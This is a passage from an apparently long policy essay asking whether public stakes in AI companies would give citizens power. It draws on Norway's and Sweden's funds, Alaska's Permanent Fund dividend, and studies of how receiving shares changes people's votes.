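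Their other alternative is a "public option", an AI model that a public institution builds and runs, so that private companies have to match it to win customers. They point to Apertus, a Swiss model built by researchers and public servants on public computers. This would give a government direct control of at least one AI system without a stake in anybody's profits. They concede that Apertus doesn't seriously compete on performance with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. People who can get much better answers from a private company will probably keep using it, and the public model will put little pressure on private companies.

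Wilkins and Tucker reply to critics of public ownership by arguing that most large economies own shares in important companies and have used them to keep jobs at home. One of their examples is Volkswagen. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20 percent of the carmaker's votes, enough to block major decisions, which need more than 80 percent. In December 2024 Volkswagen backed away from closing several German factories and agreed to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without compulsory redundancies. But workers' representatives also held half the seats on its supervisory board, and about 100,000 workers had just gone on strike. The public stake may have helped, but the workers also had the kind of leverage that full automation would remove.

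Volkswagen also illustrates what Schneier fears. In 2015 American regulators caught the company cheating on emissions tests. Stephan Weil, who was both premier of Lower Saxony and a member of Volkswagen's supervisory board, sent the company a draft of his speech about the scandal before giving it to the state parliament. Weil later said that Volkswagen had only checked facts and legal points, and that his criticism of the company stayed in. Even so, a premier with no seat on the board would have had less reason to send the draft.

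### Norway's fund and its ethics rules

Control of Norway's oil fund passes from voters to parliament, which sets the general rules, then to the finance ministry, and then to the central bank, which manages the money and votes the shares. The fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10 percent of a listed company's votes. It owns shares in thousands of companies, with an average stake of about 1.5 percent. It publishes its votes five days before each meeting, which is better disclosure than most private managers provide.

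A stake of that size rarely decides a shareholder vote. In November 2025 the fund, which owned roughly 1 percent of Tesla, voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but the package passed with more than three-quarters of the votes.

If the fund can't change a company, it can sell its shares. Since 2004 an ethics council has recommended companies to exclude, and the fund has dropped makers of tobacco and certain weapons, large coal companies, and firms involved in serious human rights abuses. Public opinion has seldom affected a state fund's holdings as quickly as it did in 2025. That August, the newspaper *Aftenposten* reported that the fund owned part of an Israeli company that services fighter jet engines. Norwegians were angry about the war in Gaza and had an election coming in September. Within weeks the fund had sold several Israeli holdings, and it then excluded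 five Israeli banks and the American manufacturer Caterpillar.

The reaction came nearly as quickly. The U.S. State Department objected to the Caterpillar decision. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, warned that the same ethical rules might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which are among its largest investments and supply computing services to the Israeli government. In November 2025 parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules.

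Stoltenberg had a reasonable case. The fund is supposed to follow the world market, and it can't do so without the biggest technology companies. But Norway, a rich, well-governed democracy, had set ethical limits for its investments, found that they might apply to the companies leading the AI boom, and put them on hold. Citizens' elected representatives made that decision openly, so citizens still had control through them, but the country had a great deal of money at stake.

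This is better evidence for Schneier's argument than the example he and his co-author chose. They blame the fund's oil shares for Norway's reluctance to act on climate change. But the fund owns only small stakes in foreign oil companies, and the Norwegian state earns far more from taxing its own oil fields, direct shares in those fields, and its two-thirds stake in Equinor, the national oil company. Dependence on oil has not stopped all climate policy, as Norway has taxed carbon since 1991, but the state has kept issuing licences to look for more oil.

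### Sweden's attempt to buy control

Sweden has come closer to the Sanders plan than any other democracy. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, the main confederation of Swedish trade unions, proposed that large companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to funds run by the unions. The money would stay in the company, as it would under the Sanders bill, and existing shareholders' stakes would be diluted. If a company earned 10 percent a year on its capital, it would issue shares worth 2 percent of that capital annually, and the funds would own half the company after about 35 years. At a company twice as profitable, this would take about half as long.

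Meidner said openly that he wanted control. No worker would personally own shares or receive dividends, because individual shares would have spread income but left the old owners in charge. The funds would hold the stock permanently and use the income from it to buy more shares and pay for things like training.

This openness helped his opponents. The Social Democrats, who were close to LO, lost power in 1976 after 44 years in government, partly because of the funds. The party spent the next few years weakening the plan. In October 1983 tens of thousands of people, many of them business owners, marched against it in Stockholm, and that December parliament passed a much milder version. A photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rhyme in the chamber that called the funds "damned crap".

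The law created five regional funds whose boards the government appointed. Parliament kept Meidner's name for the scheme but dropped the requirement that companies issue shares to the funds, which would have transferred control. Companies instead paid cash, through a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge, and the funds used this money to buy shares on the stock exchange. No fund could hold more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company, so all five together could never reach a majority. Contributions stopped after 1990, by which time the funds owned only a few percent of the Swedish stock market.

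A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election after promising to abolish the funds, and dissolved them the following year. It used most of their assets, about 20 billion kronor, to set up research foundations and venture capital companies. Since no Swede had an account in the funds, nobody lost a payment or had a personal claim to take to court.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a tax written into law would give the public a durable stake, while a negotiated one could be unwound. Sweden's funds also rested on a tax written into law, but they lasted only eight years. A statute is harder to undo than a contract that one official can renegotiate, because repeal takes a parliamentary majority and a public argument. But it lasts only as long as its opponents lack that majority. The Sanders bill would take half of each company at once, which would at least avoid the 35-year wait in Meidner's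 plan, when companies had good reason to fight and little ownership had yet changed hands. The founders would still own half of a very valuable company, which would give them the money and a strong motive to influence the next election.

For years before the Swedish funds ended, polls showed that more Swedes opposed them than supported them. Ending them was what voters wanted, so it would be unfair to call it a theft from the public. Anyone who wants citizens to control public capital through elections has to accept that they may vote to get rid of it.

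## What power has the Alaska dividend given Alaskans?

Unlike Sweden's funds, Alaska's Permanent Fund gives people a personal reason to defend it. Since 1982 the state has used the fund, built from oil money, to pay almost every resident a yearly dividend. The governor behind the scheme hoped that recipients would protect the fund from politicians. Over four decades they have kept the fund and a dividend, but they have lost most of the yearly amount they were promised.

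### How oil money becomes a dividend

In 1969 Alaska received $900 million for leases on its new oil fields, and many residents thought the legislature spent it too quickly. Voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least 25 percent of the state's royalties, lease payments and similar mineral income must go into the fund. The rule doesn't cover taxes on oil companies, so the guaranteed share of all oil revenue is closer to 11 percent.

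The constitution protects only the principal, which is the money paid in. The state may invest the principal but would need another constitutional amendment to spend it. The income from the investments goes into an earnings reserve account, which legislators can spend by a simple majority. An ordinary statute sets the dividend. Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, a state supreme court opinion, lays out the formula, which amounts to this:

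*dividend* = ½ × 21% × (*net income of the last five years*) ÷ (*number of eligible residents*)

The formula gives residents about half of what the fund earns in an average year, because 21 percent of five years' income is slightly more than one average year's income, and residents get half of that. If the fund earned $4 billion a year and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $3,500. Averaging over five years keeps one bad year on the stock market from wiping out the payment.

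The fund grew from a first deposit of $734,000 in 1977 to $91.9 billion in 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows* (2026). The 2026 balance is about $150,000 per dividend recipient, but recipients can't sell a share of the fund or leave one to their children, and they stop getting the dividend if they move away. Residents also have no right to control the fund. The governor appoints the trustees who oversee the investments, and Alaskans don't vote on what the fund buys or how its managers vote its shares.

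### Hammond's "militant ring"

Jay Hammond, who proposed the fund as governor, had earlier tried to give people something closer to shares. In the 1960s he managed Bristol Bay Borough, a fishing district where people from elsewhere took home 97 percent of the earnings from the catch. In *Diapering the Devil*, Hammond (2012) recalls proposing a 3 percent tax on the catch, which the borough would invest, giving each resident one new dividend-paying share every year. Voters rejected the tax twice and accepted it only after Hammond dropped the shares and offered to abolish residential property tax. The money then went mostly into local government.

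Hammond wanted Alaskans to feel that they owned the fund, because he thought owners would look after their property. They would object to bad investments, which would reduce their dividends, and to politicians trying to spend the money. He wanted a "militant ring of dividend recipients" around the fund, according to *We must elect leaders to save the PFD and the Permanent Fund*, a 2018 opinion piece in the Anchorage Daily News. The dividend was meant to create a constituency that would protect the fund where a law alone might not.

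The first version of the dividend, which the legislature passed in 1980, somewhat resembled the Bristol Bay shares. Each adult would get $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, up to $1,050 for someone who had lived there for all 21 years. Residents who had arrived in 1978 sued, and in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the U.S. Supreme Court struck the plan down, with one justice dissenting. Alaska wanted to reward people for past contributions, but the court worried that allowing this would let states distribute any other benefit by length of residence too.

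Alaska paid everyone an equal $1,000 that year instead. The dividend no longer resembled a holding that a person builds up over a lifetime. But the ruling probably widened the group Hammond was counting on to defend the fund, because a recent arrival now had as much to lose as someone who had lived there since statehood.

### The ring holds

For its first three decades, the dividend did roughly what Hammond wanted. Legislators could have spent the earnings on government at any time, but they mostly paid the dividend and reinvested much of the rest. Some of the dividend's supporters still thought this arrangement was too fragile. A text in the Alaska Legislature's files warns that a simple majority, with the governor's support, could eliminate dividends and spend all of the fund's earnings. It argues for a constitutional amendment, proposed in the late 1990s, that would have required a popular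 vote before anyone could cut the dividend. Hammond endorsed the amendment, but it never became law.

The first serious test came in September 1999, after the oil price had been as low as $9 a barrel, when the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Governor Tony Knowles and many other elected officials urged a yes vote, and the yes campaign spent far more than its opponents, but nearly 84 percent voted no.

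The vote was only advisory, but politicians obeyed it. The state could afford to keep paying because oil prices had started to recover, and the dividend reached $1,964 in 2000. Alaskans had won easily, but the dispute had become much less urgent by the time they voted.

Alaska's other big savings account, the Constitutional Budget Reserve, offers better evidence for Hammond's theory. The reserve, which the state set up in 1991, pays no dividend, and legislators need a three-quarters vote to draw on it. That is much stronger formal protection than the Permanent Fund's earnings had, yet legislators drew on the reserve often. Dave Donley, a former state senator, explained that the high threshold let the minority party demand spending of its own in return for its votes. The comparison is imperfect because the reserve was meant for bad years, but it suggests that people expecting a dividend can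 protect money better than a voting rule can.

The fund's first director, Dave Rose, also called the dividend the fund's strongest defence, in a remark that Hickel quotes. That is plausible for the earnings, but the constitution protected the principal in any case, so it is hard to know how much the dividend helped the principal survive.

### One governor cuts the dividend in half

The price of oil fell from an average of $108 a barrel in the 2014 fiscal year to $50 in 2017, and state revenue fell by about 80 percent. This time prices did not recover enough to balance the budget. In May 2016 the legislature followed the formula as usual and approved about $1.36 billion for dividends. In June Governor Bill Walker, an independent, used the line-item veto to cut that to $696 million, so each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,052.

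Alaska's legislators needed three-quarters of their members to override the veto. They met in July and did not even hold a vote on it.

State senator Bill Wielechowski then sued with two former legislators, one of whom was Hammond's close friend Clem Tillion. Under the 1976 amendment, the fund's income goes to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs argued that the dividend statute did provide otherwise, so the money should go to residents automatically, leaving the governor nothing to veto.

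The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in August 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to earmark its revenue because the drafters wanted the legislature and governor to choose their priorities every year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for oil money going into the fund, but Winfree read it as making none for income coming out. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The court pointed out that legislators had approved the transfer every year since 1982. The dividend had always legally depended on a yearly decision to pay it, although Alaskans had come to think of it as a right.

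The rules also make the dividend much easier to cut than to raise. Paying the full formula amount requires both chambers to approve the money and the governor not to veto any of it. Either chamber can cut the dividend by refusing to approve the full amount, and a governor can cut it by veto with the support of little more than a quarter of the legislators. A governor who wants a larger dividend has no matching power, because a veto can only remove money.

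### A formula on the books

The 2018 law on withdrawals made the cut easier to repeat, because the same yearly withdrawal now had to pay for both dividends and government, and the law set no share for either. The House had wanted a third of the withdrawal to go to dividends and the Senate a quarter. The law also capped the withdrawal, which is a sensible way to stop a legislature from draining its savings. The cap was 5.25 percent of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six years, and it later dropped to 5 percent. Since a growing fund is worth more than its past average, the first cap came to about 4.2 percent of the fund's current value.

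The old dividend formula is still law, but it is hard to follow while also keeping to the limit on withdrawals. The fund sent the state $3.8 billion in its latest fiscal year. A full dividend would cost $2.4 billion, leaving $1.4 billion for everything else, while a $1,000 dividend would leave about $3.2 billion. Legislators have generally kept to the withdrawal limit but have essentially ignored the dividend formula, according to KTOO's *Conservative activist Bernadette Wilson joins 2026 Alaska governor’s race* (2025).

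| Year | Paid to each resident | What the old formula would have paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,052 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | Over $2,300 |
| 2018 | $1,600 | About $2,700 |
| 2026 | $1,000, plus $200 in energy relief | About $3,800 |

Dividend payments have risen and fallen with the state budget. In 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up oil prices, residents got $3,284, including $662 in energy relief, the largest payment ever before adjusting for inflation. In 2025 they got $1,000, the smallest ever after inflation, although the fund was worth far more than in 2015, when it paid twice as much.

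Voters reacted in the 2018 governor's race. Walker dropped out shortly before the election, for several reasons, and Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won after promising full dividends and repayment of the money withheld since 2016. In 2019 Dunleavy vetoed more than $400 million of state spending. Deep cuts to the University of Alaska helped start a campaign to recall him, and he then restored some of the money. Voters re-elected him in 2022. Supporters of the old dividend formula had an ally as governor for eight years but still did not get it back.

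### The 2026 budget and election

Dunleavy's last budget proposal included a Permanent Fund dividend (PFD) of about $3,800 and a $1.8 billion withdrawal from state savings. In April the House chose $1,500 instead and passed its budget by 21 votes to 19, as Smith (2026) reports in *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*. Negotiators then settled on $1,000. They added $200 to share some of the extra revenue after the war in Iran drove up oil prices (Persily, 2026).

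Unlike the 2016 cut, which came during an oil crash, this one came during a windfall. North Slope oil averaged $67 a barrel for the first eight months of the fiscal year, then stayed well above $100 from mid-March, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*. Will Stapp, a Republican who wanted larger payments, complained, "We are absolutely swimming in money." The majority put most of the new money into schools, infrastructure and help with energy costs. It had a reasonable case, since a full dividend would still have taken hundreds of millions of dollars from savings and nobody could count on the war to keep prices high.

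The House passed the final deal by another 21–19 vote, so the supporters of a larger dividend were not a fringe group. Dunleavy could do little to change the deal. His vetoes saved $57.8 million of general state funds, according to the Office of the Alaska Governor's *Governor Dunleavy signs FY 2027 budget with expanded support for school infrastructure*, but could not add that money to dividends. The first payments went out on October 1, and nearly 600,000 people were due to receive one, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). A family of four got $4,800 instead of the roughly $15,200 the formula would have given them.

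A month later Alaskans elected a new governor, and the candidates had offered quite different dividends. Walker, running again, proposed to end the programme with one payment of $10,000 per person, as Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*. At 5 percent interest, even the reduced dividend of $1,000 a year is worth $20,000 if paid for ever, so people would have received about half its value. Walker was not among the four candidates in November.

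Bernadette Wilson, a Republican, promised in her official candidate statement to restore the statutory dividend. Dave Bronson, also a Republican, told the Juneau Independent in a questionnaire that this would cost $2.4 billion, but admitted that the state couldn't cover that immediately. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, a Democrat, told Heckart (2026) that he had supported dividends of $1,000 to $2,000 as a legislator, and rejected promises of "the sun, the moon and the stars". He wants to replace the dividend formula with a fixed percentage of the fund's value.

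Kreiss-Tomkins won with 50.8 percent of the vote, against 28.1 percent for Wilson and 13.6 percent for Bronson (Bickerton, 2026, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). Democrats did well across the country that day, largely because voters were angry with President Trump about the cost of living and the war, so the result should not be read as a referendum on the dividend. Still, a candidate who openly opposed the old formula won a majority in a state that usually elects Republicans. In 1999, that position would have looked likely to lose an election. None of the evidence suggests that a candidate could win while promising to pay no dividend at all.

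### What the money has done for people

The dividend has raised people's incomes considerably. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people in work, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. One likely explanation is that some people worked less, while residents' local spending of their dividends created jobs for others.

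Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, estimated in 2024 that the dividend had reduced the number of Alaskans below the federal poverty line by 20 to 40 percent. Among Indigenous people in rural areas, it lowered the poverty rate from 28 percent to less than 22 percent. Much of this evidence comes from years with larger payments, so today's $1,000 payment probably reduces poverty less.

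There is much less evidence on political behaviour. The Center for Global Development, a think tank that has promoted similar payments for other oil producers, says the dividend "seems to have helped" create unusually high public interest in how Alaska handles its money. This is an informed impression rather than a measurement, but it fits with Alaska's elections, in which newspapers ask every candidate for governor to name a figure for the dividend. Candidates in few other states face a comparable question about state investment income.

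The dividend has also produced some organised defenders. Hickel (2017) writes on behalf of one group, Permanent Fund Defenders, in *Alaskans have a right to consent to PFD and fund changes*. Its members include people who worked with Hammond to create the fund. The group has kept the issue alive but has had no more success with the formula than the governor had.

### Why the fund survived and the formula didn't

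The simplest explanation is legal, but it is only partial. Alaskans kept what the constitution protected and lost what only a statute protected. However, the statute had worked for more than thirty years, and the legislators who ignored it in 2026 could have afforded to pay considerably more than they did, so the politics must also have changed.

In *My writing on the Alaska Permanent Fund dividend*, McCabe, a Republican state legislator, complains that since 2016 the dividend has been included in the operating budget, where voters can hardly see who voted for it. A legislator who votes for the budget votes for schools and police as well as a $1,000 dividend. This may well blur responsibility. But in 2026 House members argued over the size of the dividend for days and split by caucus, so a voter who cared could find out where each member stood.

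Taxes probably matter more. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax. An interviewer in Lund's *Alaska gubernatorial candidates* recalls that Hammond disliked the repeal but did not veto it, and later regretted it. While oil paid for the government, residents could have a full dividend and no income tax. When oil revenue fell, the state had to raise taxes, cut services or take money from the dividend. The Permanent Fund now supplies more than 60 percent of the general-purpose budget, so the government competes with residents for the same earnings.

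The choice between a smaller dividend and an income tax divides Alaskans by income. Every recipient loses the same amount when the dividend falls, but a rich household would lose much more from an income tax. Keithley (2026), in *Does “Pro-Math” mean “Pro-Wealthy”?*, uses university estimates to compare ways of raising $500 million a year. Taking it from dividends costs the poorest fifth of households 5.03 percent of their income and the richest fifth 0.62 percent. A flat tax on income would cost every group 1.2 percent. Keithley campaigns for larger dividends, but the basic pattern is arithmetic, since $1,000 is a larger share of a small income. Cutting the dividend therefore takes the largest share of income from the people with the least money to spend on politics.

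Alaskans' power over the dividend came from their votes, which they would have had without a fund. As holders of a stake, they could not insist on the payment described in the statute or move their share of the capital elsewhere. The smaller dividend may still reflect what they wanted, since Alaskans want good schools and dislike taxes, and a smaller dividend leaves more money for schools with less need for taxes. Their elected representatives made that choice in public. By October, even Kreiss-Tomkins, who had earlier called broad taxes more or less inevitable, was sceptical of a sales tax.

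Alaska is a limited guide to a future without work, because most Alaskans have wages and few could live on a dividend, even at $3,800. Losing half of it is mostly an annoyance to them. People with no other income would presumably fight much harder to keep it, and would be less willing to give up part of it to fund schools or ferries.

Citizens receiving an AI dividend would also have less leverage than Alaskans. Alaska's government already gets very little of its revenue from taxing residents' earnings, so it resembles the rentier states that Drago and Laine worry about. But it still needs teachers, police officers and oil workers, who can strike or move to another state. Those workers also vote in competitive elections and can take the government to court. Even with this leverage, and a cheque every autumn to remind them of the dividend, Alaskans could not preserve its formula. Alaska is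 probably a favourable case for the idea that a dividend lets people defend its size, but the idea was not well supported there.

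## Do people who receive shares become a political force?

Governor Hammond expected Alaskans to guard the fund that paid them, and others have long assumed that property changes its owner's politics. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1873 that a worker who owned a small house was no longer a proletarian. President George W. Bush wanted to move part of Social Security, the American state pension, into private accounts. Some of his supporters argued that wider share ownership would also win voters for the right, according to Naked Capitalism's *how financial markets shape social values and political views* (2021).

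Alaska is a poor place to test this because nearly everyone there gets the dividend, leaving no similar group to compare them with. Researchers elsewhere have compared new owners with people who received nothing. They have found good evidence that even small holdings can change opinions and votes, but much less evidence that new owners organise to defend what they own.

### Fifty dollars before an election

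About six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly selected 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to be offered financial assets worth about $50 or $100. Most of the assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares. Each week, for up to seven weeks, participants learned what their holding was worth and could trade up to a tenth of it. Anyone who made no decision that week lost the tenth. The researchers asked the political questions in separate surveys. When they asked participants what could be learned from the study, only one mentioned the election.

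The offer of assets moved votes to the left, which in Israel mainly means parties that favour peace negotiations. Left-wing parties got 24.8 percent of the vote in the control group and 30.9 percent among people who had been offered assets. Right-wing parties got 35.8 percent in the control group and 31.2 percent among those offered assets. Centrist voters, who change sides easily, were overrepresented in the sample. After Jha and Shayo corrected for this, the left's gain was 4.3 points. Turnout did not change noticeably.

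People offered $100 in assets moved only slightly more than people offered $50. Among the 943 participants who answered another survey a year later, those who had been offered assets were still 4.9 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the left.

But these voters were not protecting an investment. About a third of the asset group had to give up their holdings just before the election, and their votes shifted at least as much as those of people who kept theirs. Jha and Shayo think that following the market made people pay attention to what the conflict cost the country. Participants with assets became more likely to predict that a peace agreement would help Israel's economy, though not their own finances, and they followed more financial news outlets. Their opinions on taxes, poverty and privatisation hardly changed.

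The experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than Hammond's. Participants also had to look at their holdings every week, which most current proposals would not require. A child whose Trump Account sits in an index fund until age 18 has no decisions to make, and an American with a claim on the Sanders fund would have none either.

### Moves to the right in England and Finland

Margalit and Shayo (2021), in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, gave people from a national sample in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks. Sixty-two percent of the participants had never invested in the stock market before (Margalit and Shayo 2017, an earlier version of the paper). Investing in shares moved their opinions to the right. They put more weight on merit and personal responsibility and less on equality, and became more willing to privatise national insurance, the system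 that pays for British state pensions. Margalit and Shayo (2021) attribute the shift to greater familiarity with markets and less distrust of them.

The same method had moved Israelis left, though on a different issue. Jha and Shayo also mention a follow-up before the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which undecided British voters who could trade suitable shares became much more likely to vote to stay in the European Union. In all three experiments, people seem to have moved towards what they thought was good for markets or the wider economy.

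Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2013), in *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, studied people who became shareholders almost by accident. Finns used to get a telephone line by buying a certificate in their local, customer-owned phone company. In 1998 and 1999, three of the 17 such companies listed on the stock exchange and swapped the certificates for shares. About 120,000 people who had held no listed stock became shareholders. Each certificate turned into shares worth €262, €2,145 or €3,088, depending on the company, and roughly 75 to 85 percent of recipients still held them three years later.

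Kaustia and colleagues compared postcode areas in the 1995 and 2003 elections, allowing for differences in income, wealth, education and earlier voting patterns. Their most cautious estimate was that the main right-of-centre party gained about 1 percentage point in an average area. The published version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* puts the gain at 1.7 to 2.7 points. The estimated rise in turnout was too small to distinguish from chance.

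Self-interest is an unlikely explanation. Customers of the largest company lost a discount of about €60 a year on their phone bills, and the company gained the same amount in taxable profit. A cut of one percentage point in the tax rate was therefore worth about 60 cents a year to each of them. Kaustia and colleagues suspect instead that owning a listed share made people pay more attention to the economy and think of themselves as investors.

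The larger estimates are a little hard to believe. Share ownership rose by about 8 percentage points more in the converted areas than elsewhere. Allowing for children and non-voters, roughly one new shareholder in six would have to switch to the main right-of-centre party for it to gain 2 points, unless relatives switched too. By comparison, the net movement to the left in the Israeli experiment was about one person in 16. Two of the three companies also served Helsinki and Tampere, which were centres of Finland's technology boom in those years, and the statistical controls may have missed some of the boom's effects. Still, the effect was in the same direction as in the English experiment, and the Finns voted up to five years after they got their shares.

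### Britain's popular capitalism

Britain tried to create new owners on a much larger scale. Conservative governments sold British Telecom in 1984, British Gas in 1986 and many other state companies, often at prices that gave first-time investors a quick profit. The number of individual shareholders rose from about 3 million in 1979 to about 11 million in the early 1990s, but many owned shares in only one or two companies. Yet the proportion of the stock market owned by individuals fell from 28 percent in 1981 to about 20 percent ten years later, as pension funds and other institutions bought more.

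The Conservatives were re-elected in 1987 and 1992, but it is hard to say how many votes the share sales won them, because people chose whether to buy and those who already liked the government were probably keener. In 1997 Labour won a landslide after promising a special tax on the privatised utilities, which raised £5.2 billion. Labour had by then given up its plans to take most of the companies back into state ownership, and the number of shareholders may have been one reason. If so, shareholders had enough influence to help keep the companies private but not to prevent the tax. By the late 2010s, majorities in polls regularly favoured returning water and the railways to public ownership.

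A house is worth far more than a few hundred pounds of shares, so owning one might have a stronger effect. From 1980, Britain's Right to Buy let council tenants, who rent from local authorities, buy their homes at a large discount. They had bought about 2.8 million homes by the early 2000s. *Does homeownership reduce crime?* (2023) reports that the policy raised Britain's home ownership rate by more than 10 percentage points by the 1990s, and that property crime fell, partly because existing tenants changed their behaviour.

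The evidence on votes is weaker. The London Economic reports that nearly 60 percent of people who owned their homes outright voted Conservative in 2019, but those owners are older than average, and older people were more likely to vote Conservative anyway. The economist Marta Schoch compared owners with renters in England and Wales as house prices rose between 1995 and 2007. She found that the rise in housing wealth made owners more likely to support the Conservatives but no more opposed to state ownership of public services, as summarised in Vowles (2019), *Support for Conservative Party rises with UK house prices, new research reveals*.

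The Right to Buy also shows how a group of new owners can shrink as people sell their property. Private landlords now own more than four in ten of the council homes sold under the scheme, according to the New Statesman (2021). In London, where home ownership had fallen below 50 percent, the Conservatives held only 21 of 73 parliamentary seats. High house prices and other changes in the city contributed to this, so the resales were not the only cause. But a government that wanted a permanent class of owners would have to consider who would own the assets thirty years later.

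### When owners organise

Defending an asset takes much more effort than voting for a different party. It requires meetings, money and lawyers, often for years, and neither the experiments nor the Finnish study shows new owners doing that.

Shareholders in Railtrack, which owned Britain's railway tracks and stations, won compensation from the government only after large investment firms threatened to sue. The government had sold the company to investors in 1996, and about 250,000 individuals held shares when ministers put it into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001. The government at first refused to pay compensation, but later contributed £300 million to a payout of about £2.50 a share, compared with a last market price of £2.80. Nearly 50,000 small shareholders sued the former transport secretary for more but lost in 2005.

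So small owners can organise, at least when they lose a visible asset overnight and can blame a particular minister. The small owners in this case also had the support of large investors, who probably did more to get the payout. If a government let an AI dividend fall slightly behind prices each year, people would have much less to organise around. Defenders of Alaska's old dividend formula have also kept campaigning, but they haven't got it back.

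A case from the seventeenth century is more encouraging. Jha studied members of the English parliament who could buy shares in overseas trading companies, and found that owning shares made them more likely to support parliament's supremacy over the king. This is probably the closest result to what Hammond hoped for, since owners helped to limit a ruler who could threaten their property. But these owners already had political power as members of parliament, and the shares gave them a new reason to use it.

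The same is true of large investors today. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues found in *Investing in influence* that after an institution buys a large stake in an American company, donations from the company's political action committee, the body through which it funds candidates, become more similar to the investor's own. This also happens when the institution buys the shares because the company has joined an index. If millions of citizens held AI shares through index funds, the fund managers might gain political influence from the citizens' capital even if the citizens did nothing.

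### Would owners protect AI companies or restrain them?

President Trump expects public stakes to make AI more popular. "They're gonna like it better," he told reporters in June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*. Some industry leaders agree, and the industry side has discussed stakes of 1 to 5 percent. If they are right, the companies would gain public consent in exchange for a small share of their equity, and the new constituency would partly serve the companies' interests.

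Even a stake that seems too small to win anyone's support may affect people's politics. A safety law that cut AI companies' payouts by 10 percent would cost a citizen about $100 a year under the Sanders bill and about 60 cents a year under OpenAI's offer. A one-point tax cut was also worth 60 cents a year to the Finnish phone customers, and many of them still seem to have moved to the right. The English experiment is further evidence, because investing made people less distrustful of markets. So Trump's prediction is plausible even if nobody works out what a regulation would cost them.

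It is less clear that friendlier owners would oppose rules on AI. Schoch's homeowners changed their party preference but not their opinion of public services. In Israel, cautious people responded most to the assets, apparently because the market had made them more aware of the dangers of carrying on as before. A shareholder who thought a serious AI accident might crash the stock market could well want stricter safety tests.

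People's political incentives would also depend on which shares they owned. If a law made AI developers charge their business customers $10 billion less, someone who held only developers' shares would lose money, but someone with an index fund would also own many of those customers and might come out roughly even. The index funds in Trump Accounts should therefore give people less reason to protect AI developers than a gift of shares in OpenAI or Anthropic would.

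Sanders expects a public stake to make AI companies answer to people. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that its wealth should benefit humanity. *Sanders proposes 50% public stake in leading AI companies* (NationofChange, 2026) explains that his plan would give the public a formal part in decisions through voting shares and board seats. The experiments offer little support for the idea that owning shares in itself makes people want such a part. Participants learned about markets and changed how they voted in national elections, but there is no sign that they tried to influence the companies whose shares they traded.

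Americans already want a say over AI without having been given shares in it. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 81 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, and 89 percent wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems. If ownership lowered support for the power to block a release by 6 points, as much as it moved the left's vote in Israel, 75 percent would still support it. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but it would not turn the public against regulation.

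### The 69 percent poll

The same survey produced the figure, widely reported in July, that 69 percent of Americans want the public to own half of the big AI companies. Verasight, a polling company, questioned 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, and names no outside sponsor. It told 849 of them that a senator had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and asked whether they supported or opposed this. The 69 percent in favour consisted of 21 percent who supported it strongly and 48 percent who supported it "somewhat". The other 841 read the same question with Bernie Sanders's name in it, and 64 percent were in favour.

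Mentioning Sanders in the question affected Republicans most, lowering their support from 59 percent to 48 percent, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). That is still high for a democratic socialist's plan to take half of several very large companies.

But the question made it easy to say yes. It had no "don't know" option, although a third or more of the same sample chose "not sure" on other questions that allowed it. It also did not mention existing shareholders, who include many people with pensions, or the politicians who would appoint the fund's managers. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, presents the result as a shift in opinion that followed layoffs in the technology industry. A single survey cannot show a shift, but this one does suggest that many Americans like the idea before hearing a campaign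 against it. Supporters of Sweden's wage-earner funds might once have said the same about Swedes.

The people polled also did not yet have a stake, so their answers cannot show whether they would defend one. Most supporters were only "somewhat" in favour.

### Shares only for people who vote

In *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, Gardels describes a plan from a brainstorming session with Silicon Valley executives that would make voting a condition of ownership. Listed companies above a certain size would contribute 2 percent of their value in shares each year to a sovereign wealth fund. Every adult American who actively voted in elections would receive an account that tracked the whole stock market, and would have to leave the money there for at least 20 years. Gardels says the purpose is to give citizens both a stake in and a responsibility for the country's economic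 fortunes and political stability.

If the companies covered were worth $50 trillion, they would contribute $1 trillion in the first year, or about $6,500 for each of the roughly 155 million people who voted in the 2024 presidential election. After 20 years, when the first recipients could withdraw their money, the fund would own about a third of every company that had contributed from the start.

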